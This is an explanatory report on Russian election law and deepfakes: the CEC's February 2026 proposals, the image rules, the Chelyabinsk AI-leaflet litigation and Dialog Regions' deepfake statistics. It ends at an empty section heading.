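# Russia's election deepfake rules: the Central Election Commission's proposals of February 2026 and the law and vote that followed

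## The election commission, the Duma vote and what a deepfake is

In February 2026 Ella Pamfilova, chair of Russia's Central Election Commission (CEC), said that the commission had prepared legislative proposals against deepfakes in elections. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Narrative Radar, an automated news-summary site, describes the proposals as an aid to lawmakers dealing with synthetic media. Russians were to elect a new State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 18–20 September, and the campaign would open in June. Parliament therefore had about four months to pass a new rule if parties were to know it before they made their posters and videos. On 2 May, according to www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026), President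 Vladimir Putin signed a law restricting the use of images and voices in campaign materials. The commission cannot introduce bills itself, so the signing does not show how much of the law came from its proposals.

### The vote of September 2026

All 450 seats in the Duma come up for election every five years. Each voter receives two ballots, one listing parties and the other listing the candidates in the voter's district, as Harici's *What to know about Russia’s upcoming State Duma elections?* explains. In each of the 225 single-member districts, the candidate with the most votes wins.

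The remaining 225 seats are divided among parties that win at least 5% of the list vote, in proportion to their votes. Officials add up these parties' votes and divide by 225 to find the number of votes needed for each seat. If the total were 45 million, each seat would require 200,000 votes, and a party with 9 million would get 45 seats. District wins do not reduce a party's share of the list seats, so a party that dominates the districts can hold far more of the Duma than its list vote alone would give it. United Russia, the ruling party, won 324 seats in the 2021 election, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes.

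Russian parties rely heavily on well-known people to win votes. A party list has between 200 and 400 names, and parties fill the national section at the top, which holds up to 15, with their leaders and most recognisable people. Some of these candidates attract votes with no intention of sitting in the Duma, then pass the seat to a colleague, a practice Russians call the "locomotive". United Russia's top five in 2026 included the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and the mayor of Moscow, Sergei Sobyanin. Pertsev (2026), in *Russia’s Rubber-Stamp Duma Elections Are Exposing Schisms in Putin's Regime*, expected the party's locomotives, mostly ministers and governors, to stay in their existing jobs. A rule about whose picture may go on a poster therefore affects many parties' main appeal to voters.

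Putin's decree of 16 June set the election for 20 September and formally opened the campaign. A day later the CEC spread the voting over three days, 18 to 20 September, as has been normal in Russia since the pandemic. Voters in 33 regions could also vote online. Pamfilova said voters wanted the longer period. But in EPDE's *Electoral expert on preparations for Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections* (2025), Stanislav Andreychuk, a former co-chair of the election-monitoring movement Golos, says three-day voting harms transparency more than online voting does at its present scale, because paper ballots have to be stored overnight. He also says candidates can barely campaign at all because of wartime censorship, a ban on rallies and police seizures of printed matter. In Lipetsk, he says, the authorities confiscated 70,000 copies of a Communist newspaper, then found it lawful and returned the copies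 after the campaign had ended.

The justice ministry had 20 parties on its register, of which 17 could contest the Duma. Eleven held seats in the Duma or a regional parliament and could put up candidates without collecting signatures. The other six needed 200,000 signatures each, and Harici reports that none of them filed the necessary papers in time. After the Supreme Court removed the anti-war Yabloko party in August, ten were left:

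- the five parties already in the Duma, namely United Russia, the Communist Party (KPRF), the nationalist LDPR, A Just Russia and New People;
- five smaller ones, namely the Party of Pensioners, the Greens, Rodina, Communists of Russia and the Party of Direct Democracy.

Competition in Duma elections is limited. Pertsev describes the opposition parties in the Duma as largely loyal to Putin, but they do compete for votes because a better result strengthens their bargaining position with the Kremlin. In 2026 the Communists and New People both campaigned against the internet blackouts that had become common across the country. Campaign rules can therefore hurt these parties even when nobody expects the government to lose.

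### Who runs the election

The Russian Federation's *On Basic Guarantees of Electoral Rights* (2002), a much-amended federal law usually called the Basic Guarantees law, sets the common rules for all Russian elections. It arranges the election commissions in tiers, with the CEC at the top directing national elections. The next tiers down are regional commissions, district commissions for the single-member seats, and territorial commissions, which each cover a town or an administrative district. Precinct commissions, at the bottom, run the polling stations and count the votes.

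The CEC has 15 members with five-year terms. The president, the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Duma each appoint five. The Duma chooses its five from candidates that its factions and deputies nominate, with no more than one from any faction. The members then elect a chair, a deputy chair and a secretary from among themselves.

The commission that announced the deepfake proposals in February 2026 was close to the end of its term, and a new one took office that spring. Pertsev reports in *Ella Pamfilova's Record* that 12 of the 15 members kept their seats, and that the commission re-elected Pamfilova as chair, Nikolai Bulaev as her deputy and Natalya Budarina as secretary. Pamfilova, who is 75, has led the CEC since 2016 and is the first chair to serve a third term. Putin attended the new commission's first meeting in person and spoke about hostile interference in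 Russian elections. BTA's (2026) photographs of the meeting are dated 1 April.

The three newcomers were Anatoly Sysoev, a veteran of the war in Ukraine who had worked for the governor of the Tver region; Vasilina Kulieva, an LDPR deputy; and Alena Bulgakova, whom New People put forward. Bulgakova runs two organisations that send observers to polling stations. *Update on Preparations for the State Duma Vote* (2026), from the European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE), says many regard both as government fronts that exist to report that no violations took place. EPDE publishes the Russian Election Monitor (REM), an independent project that is consistently critical of Russian elections.

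On paper, the Basic Guarantees law makes the commissions independent of state and local authorities within their own powers. Pamfilova describes the commission as a neutral organiser under attack from people who want to discredit the vote. At a meeting with the parties before the campaign, she urged them to take the posting of observers "very seriously" and called a clean and transparent campaign a "matter of honour". Harici reports that she also quarrelled at the meeting with Yevgeny Kolyushin, the Communist on the commission. He had asked whether new software for candidates would flag false entries, and she suspected the question was a provocation. At least one member of the CEC is therefore willing to argue with its chair in front of the parties, but he has only one of fifteen votes and cannot block a decision alone.

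Critics think the legal guarantee means little. Pertsev, a political journalist, recalls that Pamfilova arrived in 2016 as a moderate liberal who worked with independent observers, and argues that she then adapted to a Kremlin that sets targets for turnout and for United Russia's result. In his account, she cut back those contacts, defended multi-day and online voting, and became a loyal assistant to Sergei Kiriyenko, who manages domestic politics for Putin. Some of this is inference about motives that outsiders cannot check, but the complaints about the lower commissions are more concrete. Russia has more than 2,500 territorial commissions, which hear complaints against the precincts beneath them, so a party without a member on one has little influence over how its complaint is handled. EPDE reports that Yabloko failed to get anyone onto any of Moscow's 127 territorial commissions, for the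 first time in 33 years. In the Orenburg region, the KPRF nominated people for all 28 commissions and the authorities accepted them in five. These figures come largely from the parties that lost out, but anyone can check the membership of the commissions named, and the figures weaken the claim that the lower tiers are neutral.

### How a bill becomes law

Article 104 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* lists who may introduce a bill: the president, the Federation Council and its individual members, Duma deputies, the government and the regional parliaments. The highest courts may also do so on matters within their jurisdiction. The CEC is not on the list, so it can draft a bill, lobby for it and comment on other people's drafts, but someone else has to submit it.

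Pamfilova has worked within that limit for years. At a youth forum outside Moscow in July 2025, she called on legislators to set rules for AI in elections and said that existing law did not account for the risks, according to www1.ru's *AI and Elections* (2025). At other times she talks as though the commission drafts laws itself. Asked why candidates in federal elections could not yet collect signatures online, she said that "we" would study the regions' experience before going ahead with a draft law. Both statements fit a practice in which the commission supplies ideas or text and deputies put their names on the bill, so those names are a poor guide to who wrote it.

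The Duma debates a bill in three readings. At the first, deputies vote on the general idea. They then propose amendments, and the second reading settles the wording, so the bill can change most at this stage. At the third, they vote on the final text as a whole. An ordinary federal law needs 226 votes, a majority of all 450 seats rather than of the deputies present.

The bill then goes to the Federation Council, which must either reject it or approve it "without changes" (Historical Dictionary of the Russian Federation, *Federal Assembly of Russia*). If it rejects the bill, the two houses can negotiate a compromise, or the Duma can override the rejection with a two-thirds vote. The president then has 14 days to sign the bill or send it back, and parliament can override a refusal only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. With United Russia holding more than two-thirds of the outgoing Duma,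 a bill that the Kremlin and the party leadership wanted could move through these stages in weeks.

### What counts as a deepfake

*Deepfake 2024* (Painter, 2024), an American law article, defines deepfakes as computer-generated counterfeits of people "saying and doing things they never said or did". Most definitions are close to that, but lawyers have not agreed on one. The Moscow legal scholar Vladimir Nikishin complains in a set of Russian-language slides, *Regulating Generative AI to Counter the Spread of Fake Information Abroad* (2026), that the lack of a shared definition makes effective countermeasures hard to design. He notes that English-speaking countries tend to use the word "deepfake" in their statutes, while others usually describe the technology.

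Three techniques produce most of what people call deepfakes, and they leave different parts of reality in place.

**Face replacement** starts from real footage of an actor. Software puts another person's face over the actor's in each frame and leaves the body and the room as filmed. In the classic method, a neural network is trained on many pictures of both people. One part of it learns to reduce a face to a compact code for pose, expression and lighting, and a second part learns to rebuild the target's face from such a code. When the second part receives the code for the actor's smile, it produces an image of the target smiling.

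**Voice cloning** uses a model to turn a sample of someone's speech, which can be as short as a few seconds, into a numerical profile of the voice. The model can then generate speech in that voice from any typed text, or convert another speaker's recording into it. Weiner and Norden, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York policy institute, write that AI tools can now do this for "any person's voice". The resulting audio can be released alone as a supposed phone call or added to real video.

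**Fully generated video** uses no original footage. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the frames match a written description or a still photograph. During the September vote, Pamfilova showed reporters an AI-generated clip in which the American rapper Kanye West seems to cast a ballot, according to Ananyeva's *Pamfilova Assesses Clip of Kanye West "Voting" in the Duma Election* (2026).

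Fraud was an early reason for official concern about deepfakes in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Targets Deepfakes Amid Surge in Phone Scams* (2024) relayed a report that the government was working on deepfake rules because criminals were posing as people's bosses to extract company information. Dialog Regions (2026), a Russian organisation that tracks false stories online, identified 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, including 288 in the last quarter of 2025. These counts include only the deepfakes it found, so better tools or more thorough searching would also raise them. They cover deepfakes on every subject and therefore give little indication of how many were aimed at voters.

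### What counts as campaign material

Russian election law regulates campaign material, which only partly overlaps with deepfakes. Campaign material is printed, audiovisual or online content that urges a vote for or against a party or candidate and is meant for a mass audience during the campaign. Candidates and parties must pay for it from their official campaign funds and give the election commission a copy before they distribute it.

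The Basic Guarantees law has separated campaigning from information since it took effect. *Changes in Election Law Concern Broadcast Media* (Boudarina, 2002) explains that only candidates and parties may spread what the law treats as election propaganda, while the mass media may report on the campaign. Election commissions also inform voters. RCOIT's *Informing Voters. Pre-election Campaigning*, a training lecture for territorial commissions, includes encouraging citizens to take part in politics in that work, so a commission's own appeal to vote is not campaign material.

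A party video with a cloned voice is both a deepfake and campaign material, while a party leaflet with an old photograph of Lenin is only campaign material. An anonymous clip in which a recognisable official appears to stuff a ballot box is a deepfake, but it is campaign material only if it also encourages viewers to support or oppose a party or candidate. Whoever made such a clip will not have submitted a copy to the commission.

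## AI in Russian campaigns and the rules that applied before 2026

Russian parties were already using generative AI openly when the Central Election Commission made its proposals in February 2026, though election law barely mentioned the technology. An older rule limited whose picture a party could put in its campaign material, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges that the rule covered computer-generated pictures. In 2025, election officials and judges in the Urals had to decide whether it also covered pictures of people who do not exist.

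### What the parties made

The LDPR was one of the first Russian parties to use AI in its work with voters. It created a neural network called "Zhirinovsky", after its founder, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who died in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Electoral Democracy* (Nitochkin, 2025) describes a system that combines Zhirinovsky's texts and recorded speech with video. By early 2025 the network had its own Telegram channel. Nitochkin, a postgraduate lawyer and an adviser in the office of Russia's Civic Chamber, a state consultative body, mentions no penalty for the network.

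The definition of campaign material may explain why. A synthetic Zhirinovsky who comments on the news between elections falls outside it, but one who asks for votes during a campaign would fall within it. The LDPR therefore could not safely use this popular character during campaigns.

In October 2023, LDPR deputies proposed a bill that would have let campaigns use AI-made images and synthetic speech without written consent from the people shown, as long as voters were aware of the technology. The government's commission on legislation declined to support it. The commission cited a Constitutional Court ruling that the special rules on campaigning exist mainly to stop voters forming a distorted idea of a candidate, and also to keep candidates equal and protect citizens who are not standing. It added that the bill conflicted with the right to privacy. Disclosure to voters would not have resolved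 that conflict, because people could still have been shown without their consent.

United Russia has used AI since 2023, according to Nitochkin, and for a wider range of work. The ruling party uses it to generate images and video, make forecasts, model how voters will react and simplify complicated material. Rules on campaign material do not cover most of this, because forecasts and voter models produce no campaign material for an election commission to inspect.

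Ilyinykh (2026), in *Election Campaigning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the local and regional elections of 14 September 2025 the start of real AI use in Russian campaigning and describes two cases. In Chuvashia, a republic on the Volga, videos showed the governor, Oleg Nikolaev, and his team walking out to music with unnaturally large animals behind them. Ilyinykh cites these videos as AI content that drew no complaint. In the Chelyabinsk region, the Communist Party ordered a leaflet with AI-generated people on it, and the regional election commission banned it.

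Neither case involved a forged video of a rival candidate or an election official. Nitochkin's example of a deepfake made to win votes comes from Indonesia, where in 2024 more than five million users watched a video of former president Suharto, who died in 2008, asking people to vote for the Golkar party. Russian campaigns may still have used such forgeries. Ilyinykh argues that most AI campaigning goes unrecorded because people either cannot tell it from real material or do not bother to complain. A flattering, realistic photograph of a candidate in a small municipal election could easily go unnoticed.

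### The rule on people's images

The restriction on images is in Article 48, paragraph 9.1, of the Basic Guarantees law and was in force by 2017. The government commission used a Constitutional Court ruling of 27 June 2017 against the LDPR's bill, and Ilyinykh attributes the same reasoning to the court's interpretation of paragraph 9.1.

The fullest official statement of the rule before 2026 is in Resolution No. 17 of the Supreme Court's Plenum, the full bench, which issues guidance that lower courts follow. The resolution, dated 25 June 2024, deals with penalties for breaking the rules on election information. It lists as unlawful any campaign material with images of any human being, "including a deceased one". The ban covers photographs, video, works of art and images made with computer technology. There are two exceptions: a party may use images of candidates it has nominated for that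 election, and candidates may use images of themselves. In both cases, the candidate may appear among an unspecified group of people, such as a crowd.

Consent is not among the exceptions. A party could not put a famous singer on its poster, even if the singer agreed, unless the singer was also its candidate. The resolution mentions consent to the use of images only for referendums. EPDE describes the rule that replaced this one in May 2026 as more generous to active politicians, who can appear if they agree.

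The Supreme Court's resolution also covered images of the dead, two years before the 2026 law. That ban is nonetheless commonly described as new. Meduza's *Russian region bars Communist Party from using Lenin in campaign materials* (2026) dates it to May 2026, and EPDE likewise treats the Communists' loss of Lenin and Stalin, and the LDPR's loss of Zhirinovsky, as new. Weak enforcement may explain the difference. Meduza, citing the business daily Kommersant, describes a case from the summer of 2026 as apparently the first in which officials applied the ban.

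Three neighbouring rules in the same law also affected AI material:

- **Minors.** Campaigns could not use images or statements of anyone who would be under 18 on voting day. The ban extended even to a candidate's own childhood photographs.
- **Statements.** A campaign could quote a person's view of a party or candidate only with that person's written consent, and it had to give the election commission proof.
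- **False images and sound.** Article 56, paragraph 1.1, prohibited misleading images, audio and video that someone passes off as genuine, including any made by computer.

The last of these, the rule on false images, was the closest Russia had to a deepfake rule for elections. It applied only if the material was misleading and somebody presented it as real, whereas the image rule had no such test. If a party released a video of Lenin asking for votes, clearly labelled as AI-made, it would comply with the rule on false images but break the image rule. A forged clip of a rival candidate confessing to a crime would break both.

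The existing rules covered cloned voices less clearly than images. Paragraph 9.1, as the Supreme Court summarised it, did not obviously apply to audio recordings, because they contain no image. The rule on false material covered a cloned voice if its makers presented it as genuine. If they said it was synthetic, only the rule on statements was left, and it is debatable whether words a person never spoke are that person's statement. The May 2026 law dealt with both voices and images.

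The rules also covered people outside the parties. On 12 December 2023 the Supreme Court held that private individuals, like media organisations, could not campaign for candidates with material from outside the official campaign, as International IDEA's *Court rules election information laws to cover private individuals* (2023) explains. The ruling was meant to cover bloggers and social media users before the 2024 elections. The maximum fine was 2,500 roubles, about $30, for each instance. The Plenum's resolution of June 2024 confirmed that people who post unlawful campaign material online are liable, as are the customer who orders it and the contractor who makes it. The law therefore covered a blogger who posted a deepfake of a candidate to turn voters against them, but the authorities had to identify the blogger, and the fine was small.

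### The Chelyabinsk leaflet

The image rule's drafters had probably not foreseen a case like the Communists' leaflet. The party's Chelyabinsk branch had signed a contract for the AI artwork, which showed people in a Soviet style. On 22 August 2025, about three weeks before the vote, the regional election commission declared the leaflet unlawful. It found that the leaflet broke both the general ban on people's images and the ban on images of minors, since some of the figures looked like children.

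The party sued, and on 10 September the Chelyabinsk regional court ruled in its favour. According to Ilyinykh, who cites both this judgment and the later appeal, the court reasoned that only a specific individual with personal data can take part in legal relations around an election, so the ban protects real people. The figures on the leaflet did not match the image of any such person. The party had also shown that it wanted the algorithm to produce abstract figures and had supplied no photographs of real people to copy. The regional prosecutor's office gave an opinion supporting the party.

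The judgment came four days before the vote. Four weeks later, on 8 October, the Second Court of Appeal of General Jurisdiction overturned it and restored the election commission's ban. The court relied on the Constitutional Court's position that campaigning must not involve manipulation or give voters a distorted idea of a candidate. The appeal judges decided that the leaflet did show people, whom they described as "attractive people in a style close to many voters". They found the leaflet unlawful because none of these people was a candidate of the party.

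The disagreement is over what counts as an image of a natural person. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance, an image made with computer technology can break the rule, but this could mean a computer-made picture of a real person, a computer-made person, or both. The same ambiguity exists without AI, since the guidance also lists works of art, and a poster artist can paint a steelworker without using a model. Ilyinykh suspects that judges would have treated a leaflet made without AI as a clear violation and that few people would have noticed the case.

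The regional court's reading is closer to the words of the rule and to part of its purpose. The Constitutional Court said the campaign rules protect citizens who are not candidates, and an invented steelworker has no privacy to protect. The ban on minors is even harder to apply to an invented child, who has no date of birth from which to calculate age on voting day.

The appeal court had to base its decision on the risk of misleading voters. That argument has some force, since a picture of cheerful, good-looking supporters can suggest popularity that a party lacks. But the leaflet was obviously Soviet-style art and the party said openly that AI had made it, so it is hard to see which voters it deceived, or about which candidate. Ilyinykh calls the decision a broad interpretation of the law and complains that interpretation was replacing rules.

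Under the appeal court's reading, any AI-generated human figure could make a party's leaflet unlawful, even if the party labelled it clearly. Parties may have been able to avoid this by showing a real candidate among the generated people, because the exceptions allow a candidate to appear among unspecified people. The Communists' leaflet did not do this.

### The Communists at the Supreme Court

In June 2026 EPDE reported that the Communist Party, which had long defended AI in campaigning, had challenged the restrictions at the Supreme Court, "albeit unsuccessfully". EPDE's single sentence on the challenge does not give the date, the party's arguments or exactly what it contested, so it is unclear whether this was an appeal in the case the party had already lost or a parallel one.

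The Chelyabinsk dispute seems the most likely source of the challenge, though EPDE does not connect the two. In a March 2026 article, Ilyinykh reported no Supreme Court ruling on the leaflet and expected that the Supreme Court or the Constitutional Court would have to give the final answer. If the challenge was a further appeal in that case, the Supreme Court probably ruled between the last weeks of 2025 and June 2026. The party could instead have challenged a regulation or an official decision directly in the Supreme Court, but not the Basic Guarantees law, because only the Constitutional Court can strike down a federal law.

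If the failed appeal was over the leaflet, it left the broad reading of the image rule in place, and the country's highest ordinary court had declined to correct it. If the Communists were challenging some other decision, the ruling might have little bearing on invented faces. Either way, they had lost in court before the new restrictions of May 2026, without winning the freedom to use AI that they had sought.

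### What legal scholars thought was missing

Russian legal scholars mostly agreed that the law had fallen behind. Ilyinykh goes furthest, arguing that the Basic Guarantees law did not regulate AI in campaigning at all, so judges had to stretch rules written for other purposes, and courts at two levels reached opposite results on the same leaflet. However, the rules on images and on false material did cover computer-made content, as the Supreme Court had explained in 2024. The law lacked a test for when a synthetic figure counts as a person, and it gave parties no way to use such a figure lawfully by disclosing that it was synthetic.

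Penalties were another weak point. Ilyinykh argues that nobody could fine the Communists for the leaflet, even though a court had found it unlawful, because the party had said from the start that AI made it and so had not passed it off as real. This argument works for the rule on false images but is less convincing for the image rule, which the Plenum's resolution lists as a separate ground for the same penalty and which does not require deception. Ilyinykh adds that there was no practice yet to show how judges would handle such cases.

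Lawyers could easily misjudge which uses of AI were legal. Earlier in 2025 Nitochkin had listed the uses he considered legal in elections, including chatbots, targeted mailings, and the creation of original pictures, slogans and videos without anyone's personal data. The Chelyabinsk Communists went on to use AI in roughly the last of these ways.

A bill before the Duma, No. 993193-8, would have allowed AI-generated images of people in Duma campaigns and required a special mark on everything made with AI. Ilyinykh notes that the dispute over the leaflet would never have arisen under such a law, but finds the bill badly drafted. It covered only Duma elections, and it would have let campaigns use photographs of real people without their knowledge to generate and publish lookalikes. The government gave the bill a negative opinion, and Ilyinykh expected it to fail. The government had also opposed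 the LDPR's 2023 proposal to allow synthetic people in return for disclosure.

Navagin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Elections*, found that most foreign rules so far were restrictive. Brazil's electoral court had banned deepfakes that harm or favour a candidate and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. South Korea had banned deepfake videos for the 90 days before a vote, while letting parties use AI internally and to encourage turnout. Bills in the United States relied mainly on telling voters when a campaign had used AI. Compared with these, Russia's rule against passing off false images looks ordinary, but its ban on pictures of nearly everyone, real or fake, is a different kind of restriction, which Navagin does not discuss.

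The scholars' proposals ranged from a voluntary agreement to close state supervision. Nitochkin thought it was too early to fully legalise AI in campaigns and considered Russia's cautious approach, in which legislation follows practice, broadly adequate. In the meantime, he wanted the parties in parliament to sign an agreement on responsible use. Such an agreement could restrain parties that worry about their reputation, but it would not bind anonymous forgers.

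Ilyinykh wanted binding rules for every type of election. Campaigns would have to label AI material and notify the election commission before using it, or face fines or the loss of their registration. To catch anonymous fakes, AI services would have to verify their users' identities and hand over the details of anyone who broke campaign law. Foreign services that refused could be blocked in Russia. Forgers could still evade these checks, as Ilyinykh partly concedes, because the state can restrict access to foreign platforms but cannot close it off completely. People who want to fake a candidate's confession are also likely to avoid services that verify their identity.

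Labels and notices for campaign material would leave out a good deal of what voters see. In *Information and Campaigning in the Context of Digital Transformation*, Turishcheva (2025), a law lecturer and secretary of the Krasnodar regional election commission, argues that the internet is eroding the boundary between informing voters and campaigning. The boundary matters for AI because the image rule applied only to campaigning. Ilyinykh saw no evident limit on using AI to inform voters about an election, and thought this might even raise turnout. An election commission could therefore put an image of an invented voter on a poster about polling hours, but a party that put the same image on a leaflet would be breaking the law.

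Kabyshev (2026), who chairs the Duma's committee on science and higher education, published *Managing the Inevitable* in a journal run by RCOIT, the election commission's training centre. He warned of forged statements by candidates and false reports from polling stations that viewers could hardly tell from real ones, and of advertisements that only a selected audience can see. He argued that networks of automated accounts can campaign without anyone being able to identify their activity as campaigning, which puts them beyond rules that depend on identifying it. He noted with interest that China requires companies to register algorithms capable of influencing public opinion. For Russia, he recommended auditing algorithms, banning manipulative technology in elections and developing Russian AI models because, he said, foreign ones carry foreign values.

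## From the first warnings to the proposals of February 2026

Russian ministries were working on deepfake rules two years before the Central Election Commission had its own proposals, but they were mainly worried about fraud. In February 2024, The Moscow Times named the digital development and interior ministries among those involved. A Duma deputy raised the question of deepfakes in elections that September. In July 2025, Pamfilova called on legislators to act, seven months before the commission announced that its proposals were ready.

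### Gorelkin's complete ban

On 9 September 2024 Anton Gorelkin, deputy chair of the Duma's committee on information policy, told parliament's newspaper that lawmakers should consider a complete ban on AI in election campaigning. He was discussing a broader bill on AI-generated content, which he hoped to present that autumn. The Russian state broadcaster RT relayed his remarks in English in *Russian MPs to tackle deepfakes* (2024).

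Gorelkin wanted to start with definitions, including what a deepfake is and what kinds exist. At a press conference the same year, he pointed out that Russian law defined fake news but not deepfakes, according to *Stop the Fakes!*, a write-up of the event. The interior ministry was preparing amendments to the Criminal Code that would make the use of AI an aggravating factor, which would let courts punish the same crime more heavily. Gorelkin thought election law could include something similar.

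A complete ban would have restricted parties far more than an aggravating factor, which matters only once somebody has broken a rule, for instance by passing off a forged recording as genuine. The ban would also have stopped honest uses, such as a clearly labelled cartoon or the Soviet-style figures that the Communists later put on their Chelyabinsk leaflet. It would have been hard to enforce too, since ordinary photo editors now include AI features and a finished poster rarely shows which ones its designer used. Gorelkin only suggested considering the ban. Ten months later, Pamfilova was still complaining that the law took no account of AI's risks in elections, so his autumn bill had evidently not solved the problem.

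### The commission's warnings in 2025

Pamfilova made her appeal at Territory of Meanings, a youth forum at the Senezh management centre outside Moscow. According to www1.ru, she was more concerned about deepfakes of electoral violations than about deepfakes of candidates. She said AI made it possible to "simulate possible violations and falsifications", which could undermine the legitimacy of an election. Somebody could make a video of an official stuffing a ballot box and release it while people were still voting. While the clip spread, the commission would have to work out which polling station it supposedly showed and check what had happened there.

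Pamfilova was confident that the authorities would cope, but she wanted legislation on AI that went "far beyond the electoral processes". The commission would first study the problems that arose in the regional and local elections of 14 September 2025 and then propose protective measures. She thought parliament could develop new rules in its autumn session. A year later, just before the Duma election, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *CEC to Propose Changes to Election Law After the Vote* (2026) reported that she planned the same sequence again.

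In the weeks before the September 2025 vote, senior members of parliament presented the danger as foreign. Vasily Piskaryov, who chairs a Duma commission that investigates foreign interference, said Western countries would use the vote to study Russia's defences and apply the lessons in 2026, according to TASS's *West plans to study Russian methods of countering election interference* (2025). He based this on an analysis of foreign organisations that Russia had expelled.

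Vladimir Dzhabarov, a senior member of the Federation Council, said that every Russian election brought mass cyberattacks on the CEC and "active use of deepfake technology", according to an interview quoted in TASS's *Russia records cyberattacks, social media manipulation ahead of elections*. He gave no examples of deepfake videos. He said that parliamentary commissions, the CEC, the digital ministry, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor and the police exchanged information, and that the state already had ways to block resources that were knowingly fake.

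If Dzhabarov was right, the authorities had more power over forged videos than Pamfilova's speech implied, because they could at least restrict access to sites that carried them. But blocking a site does not identify who made a video, and it does little about copies that people forward in private chats. Those limits were a better argument for a new law than the general claim that existing legislation ignored the risk.

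On 14 September, the main voting day, Pamfilova, speaking about attacks on the CEC's web resources, said that Russia's enemies were "probing vulnerabilities" ahead of the Duma election. She described them as smart, cynical and brash, and said that the commission was preparing just as they were, according to TASS's *Russia's enemies 'probing vulnerabilities' ahead of parliamentary polls in 2026*. Her remarks, as TASS reported them, did not mention deepfakes. They are evidence of how threatened the commission felt, but they do not support its argument for deepfake rules, because a law on synthetic video would not protect a website.

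Natalya Budarina, the commission's secretary, brought the two subjects together in November 2025 at the All-Russian Congress of Observers in Moscow. She said that an information war against Russia intensified at elections, and she listed three parts of it:

- "countless" DDoS attacks, in which attackers flood a website with requests until it stops responding;
- "bureaucratic terrorism", her term for bombarding election commissions with complaints about violations that never happened;
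- deepfakes.

Budarina expected more deepfakes before the Duma election, according to www1.ru's *CEC Forecasts More Deepfakes Before the 2026 State Duma Elections*. She said the commission had to identify threats in advance and learn to neutralise them, and that election commission members and public observers would need special training. She did not ask for a law in that account.

Her second item is the most contentious. A surge in complaints could come from people trying to obstruct the vote or from people who saw something wrong, and Budarina's remarks, as reported, do not help to tell them apart. Forged evidence creates a similar problem. Realistic fakes of ballot stuffing could damage trust in an honest count, as Pamfilova feared, but once voters have heard that such fakes are common, an official can also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Any fair rule would need someone other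 than the accused commission to decide which recordings are real.

www1.ru also reports that Pamfilova called neural networks in campaigning a "growing challenge" because deepfakes were becoming harder to tell from authentic recordings. That is a sound reason to worry, since the technology has improved quickly. The commission was much weaker on examples. In Vesti's *CEC Explains How Fraudsters Replace Polling Station Broadcasts* (2026), Pamfilova says that the commission had come across AI-altered images and video in earlier elections, but in their reported speeches of 2025 neither she nor Budarina described a particular forgery or its effect on voters.

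### The announcement of February 2026

There appears to be little public record of the announcement beyond a brief news summary. The summary gives only the month and does not describe the setting or quote Pamfilova. It presents the proposals as help for lawmakers in general, without naming a committee, party or deputy who would take them forward.

The commission does not appear to have published the proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted a ban, labels, a legal definition, heavier penalties or faster removal of fakes. Its earlier statements do not settle the matter, because Pamfilova had asked for wide-ranging legislation on AI and Budarina had asked for training. The bill that followed is not a reliable guide either, because its text may not have come from the commission.

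The proposals also came later than Pamfilova had suggested. If parliament had passed new rules in its autumn session, the parties would have had about half a year to adapt before the campaign opened in June 2026, but by February less time than that remained.

Pamfilova was right about at least one gap, because an anonymous clip of ballot stuffing can fall outside the rules on campaign material. Tighter limits on what parties may print or broadcast would not close that gap. It would take a rule that applied outside campaigning, which may be why she spoke of legislation reaching beyond elections.

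### How Dialog Regions counts deepfakes

The most detailed figures on Russian deepfakes come from Dialog Regions, a non-profit organisation that publishes rebuttals of false stories under the fact-checking brand Lapsha Media. In 2024, Vladimir Tabak was general director of both Dialog Regions and a sister organisation, Dialog. Both work closely with the state. *Artificial Intelligence in the Post-Truth Era*, by Nazarenko, a lecturer at Moscow State University, describes how government bodies alert Dialog Regions to suspicious material and help it check facts. Dialog invited federal officials to its Moscow forum, Dialog about Fakes 3.0 (2025). Dialog Regions' counts are useful, but they are not an independent check on what officials say.

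Dialog Regions uses an automatic system to scan 81,000 media outlets and 2.4 billion social media accounts, and the public can send it material through chatbots. Another system, Zefir, monitors more than 8,000 sources for forged audio and video. Zefir transcribes and translates the speech in a recording, identifies the people in it, and searches for duplicates and the original footage. Finding the original is especially helpful because a checker can then see what the forger changed. Zefir uses five machine-learning models to check for visual forgery and one to check for synthetic speech. It can also produce heat maps to explain its findings. Dialog Regions aims to check each recording in under five minutes.

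The organisation counts distinct deepfakes separately from copies. If a hundred channels post the same forged speech by a governor, that makes one deepfake and a hundred copies. The quarterly counts of distinct deepfakes are:

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–March | 7 | 4 | 68 |
| April–June | 4 | 5 | 93 |
| July–September | 3 | 46 | 178 |
| October–December | 10 | 29 | 288 |
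| **Year** | **24** | **84** | **627** |

The total for 2025 was about seven and a half times that for 2024. In October 2025 Dialog Regions had forecast a fivefold rise, according to TASS's *Russia reports record-high proliferation of deep fake videos* (2025), so the last quarter exceeded its expectations. Sergey Maklakov, who runs Dialog Regions' work against disinformation, told TASS that the number had grown by a factor of 1.5 to 2 every quarter since 2024, but the quarterly count rose ninefold in the summer of 2024 and then fell by more than a third.

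In 2025, 81% of the forgeries used face replacement, lip-syncing or both. In lip-syncing, software redraws the mouth in a genuine video of someone speaking to fit a new soundtrack. This suits forgeries of officials because officials appear in so many public videos, and the forger can leave the familiar face and office unchanged. Another 17% of the forgeries were fully generated video, and the remaining 2% combined generated audio with a real recording.

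The audience grew more slowly than the number of deepfakes. TASS reported about 55,000 copies between January and September 2025, against 9,300 in all of 2024, and 122.5 million views, 3.1 times as many as in 2024. That works out to about 360,000 views for each of the 342 distinct deepfakes that Dialog Regions had counted by then, compared with about 470,000 each in 2024. These averages don't distinguish clips that almost nobody watched from clips that spread across the country.

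### What the counts show about elections

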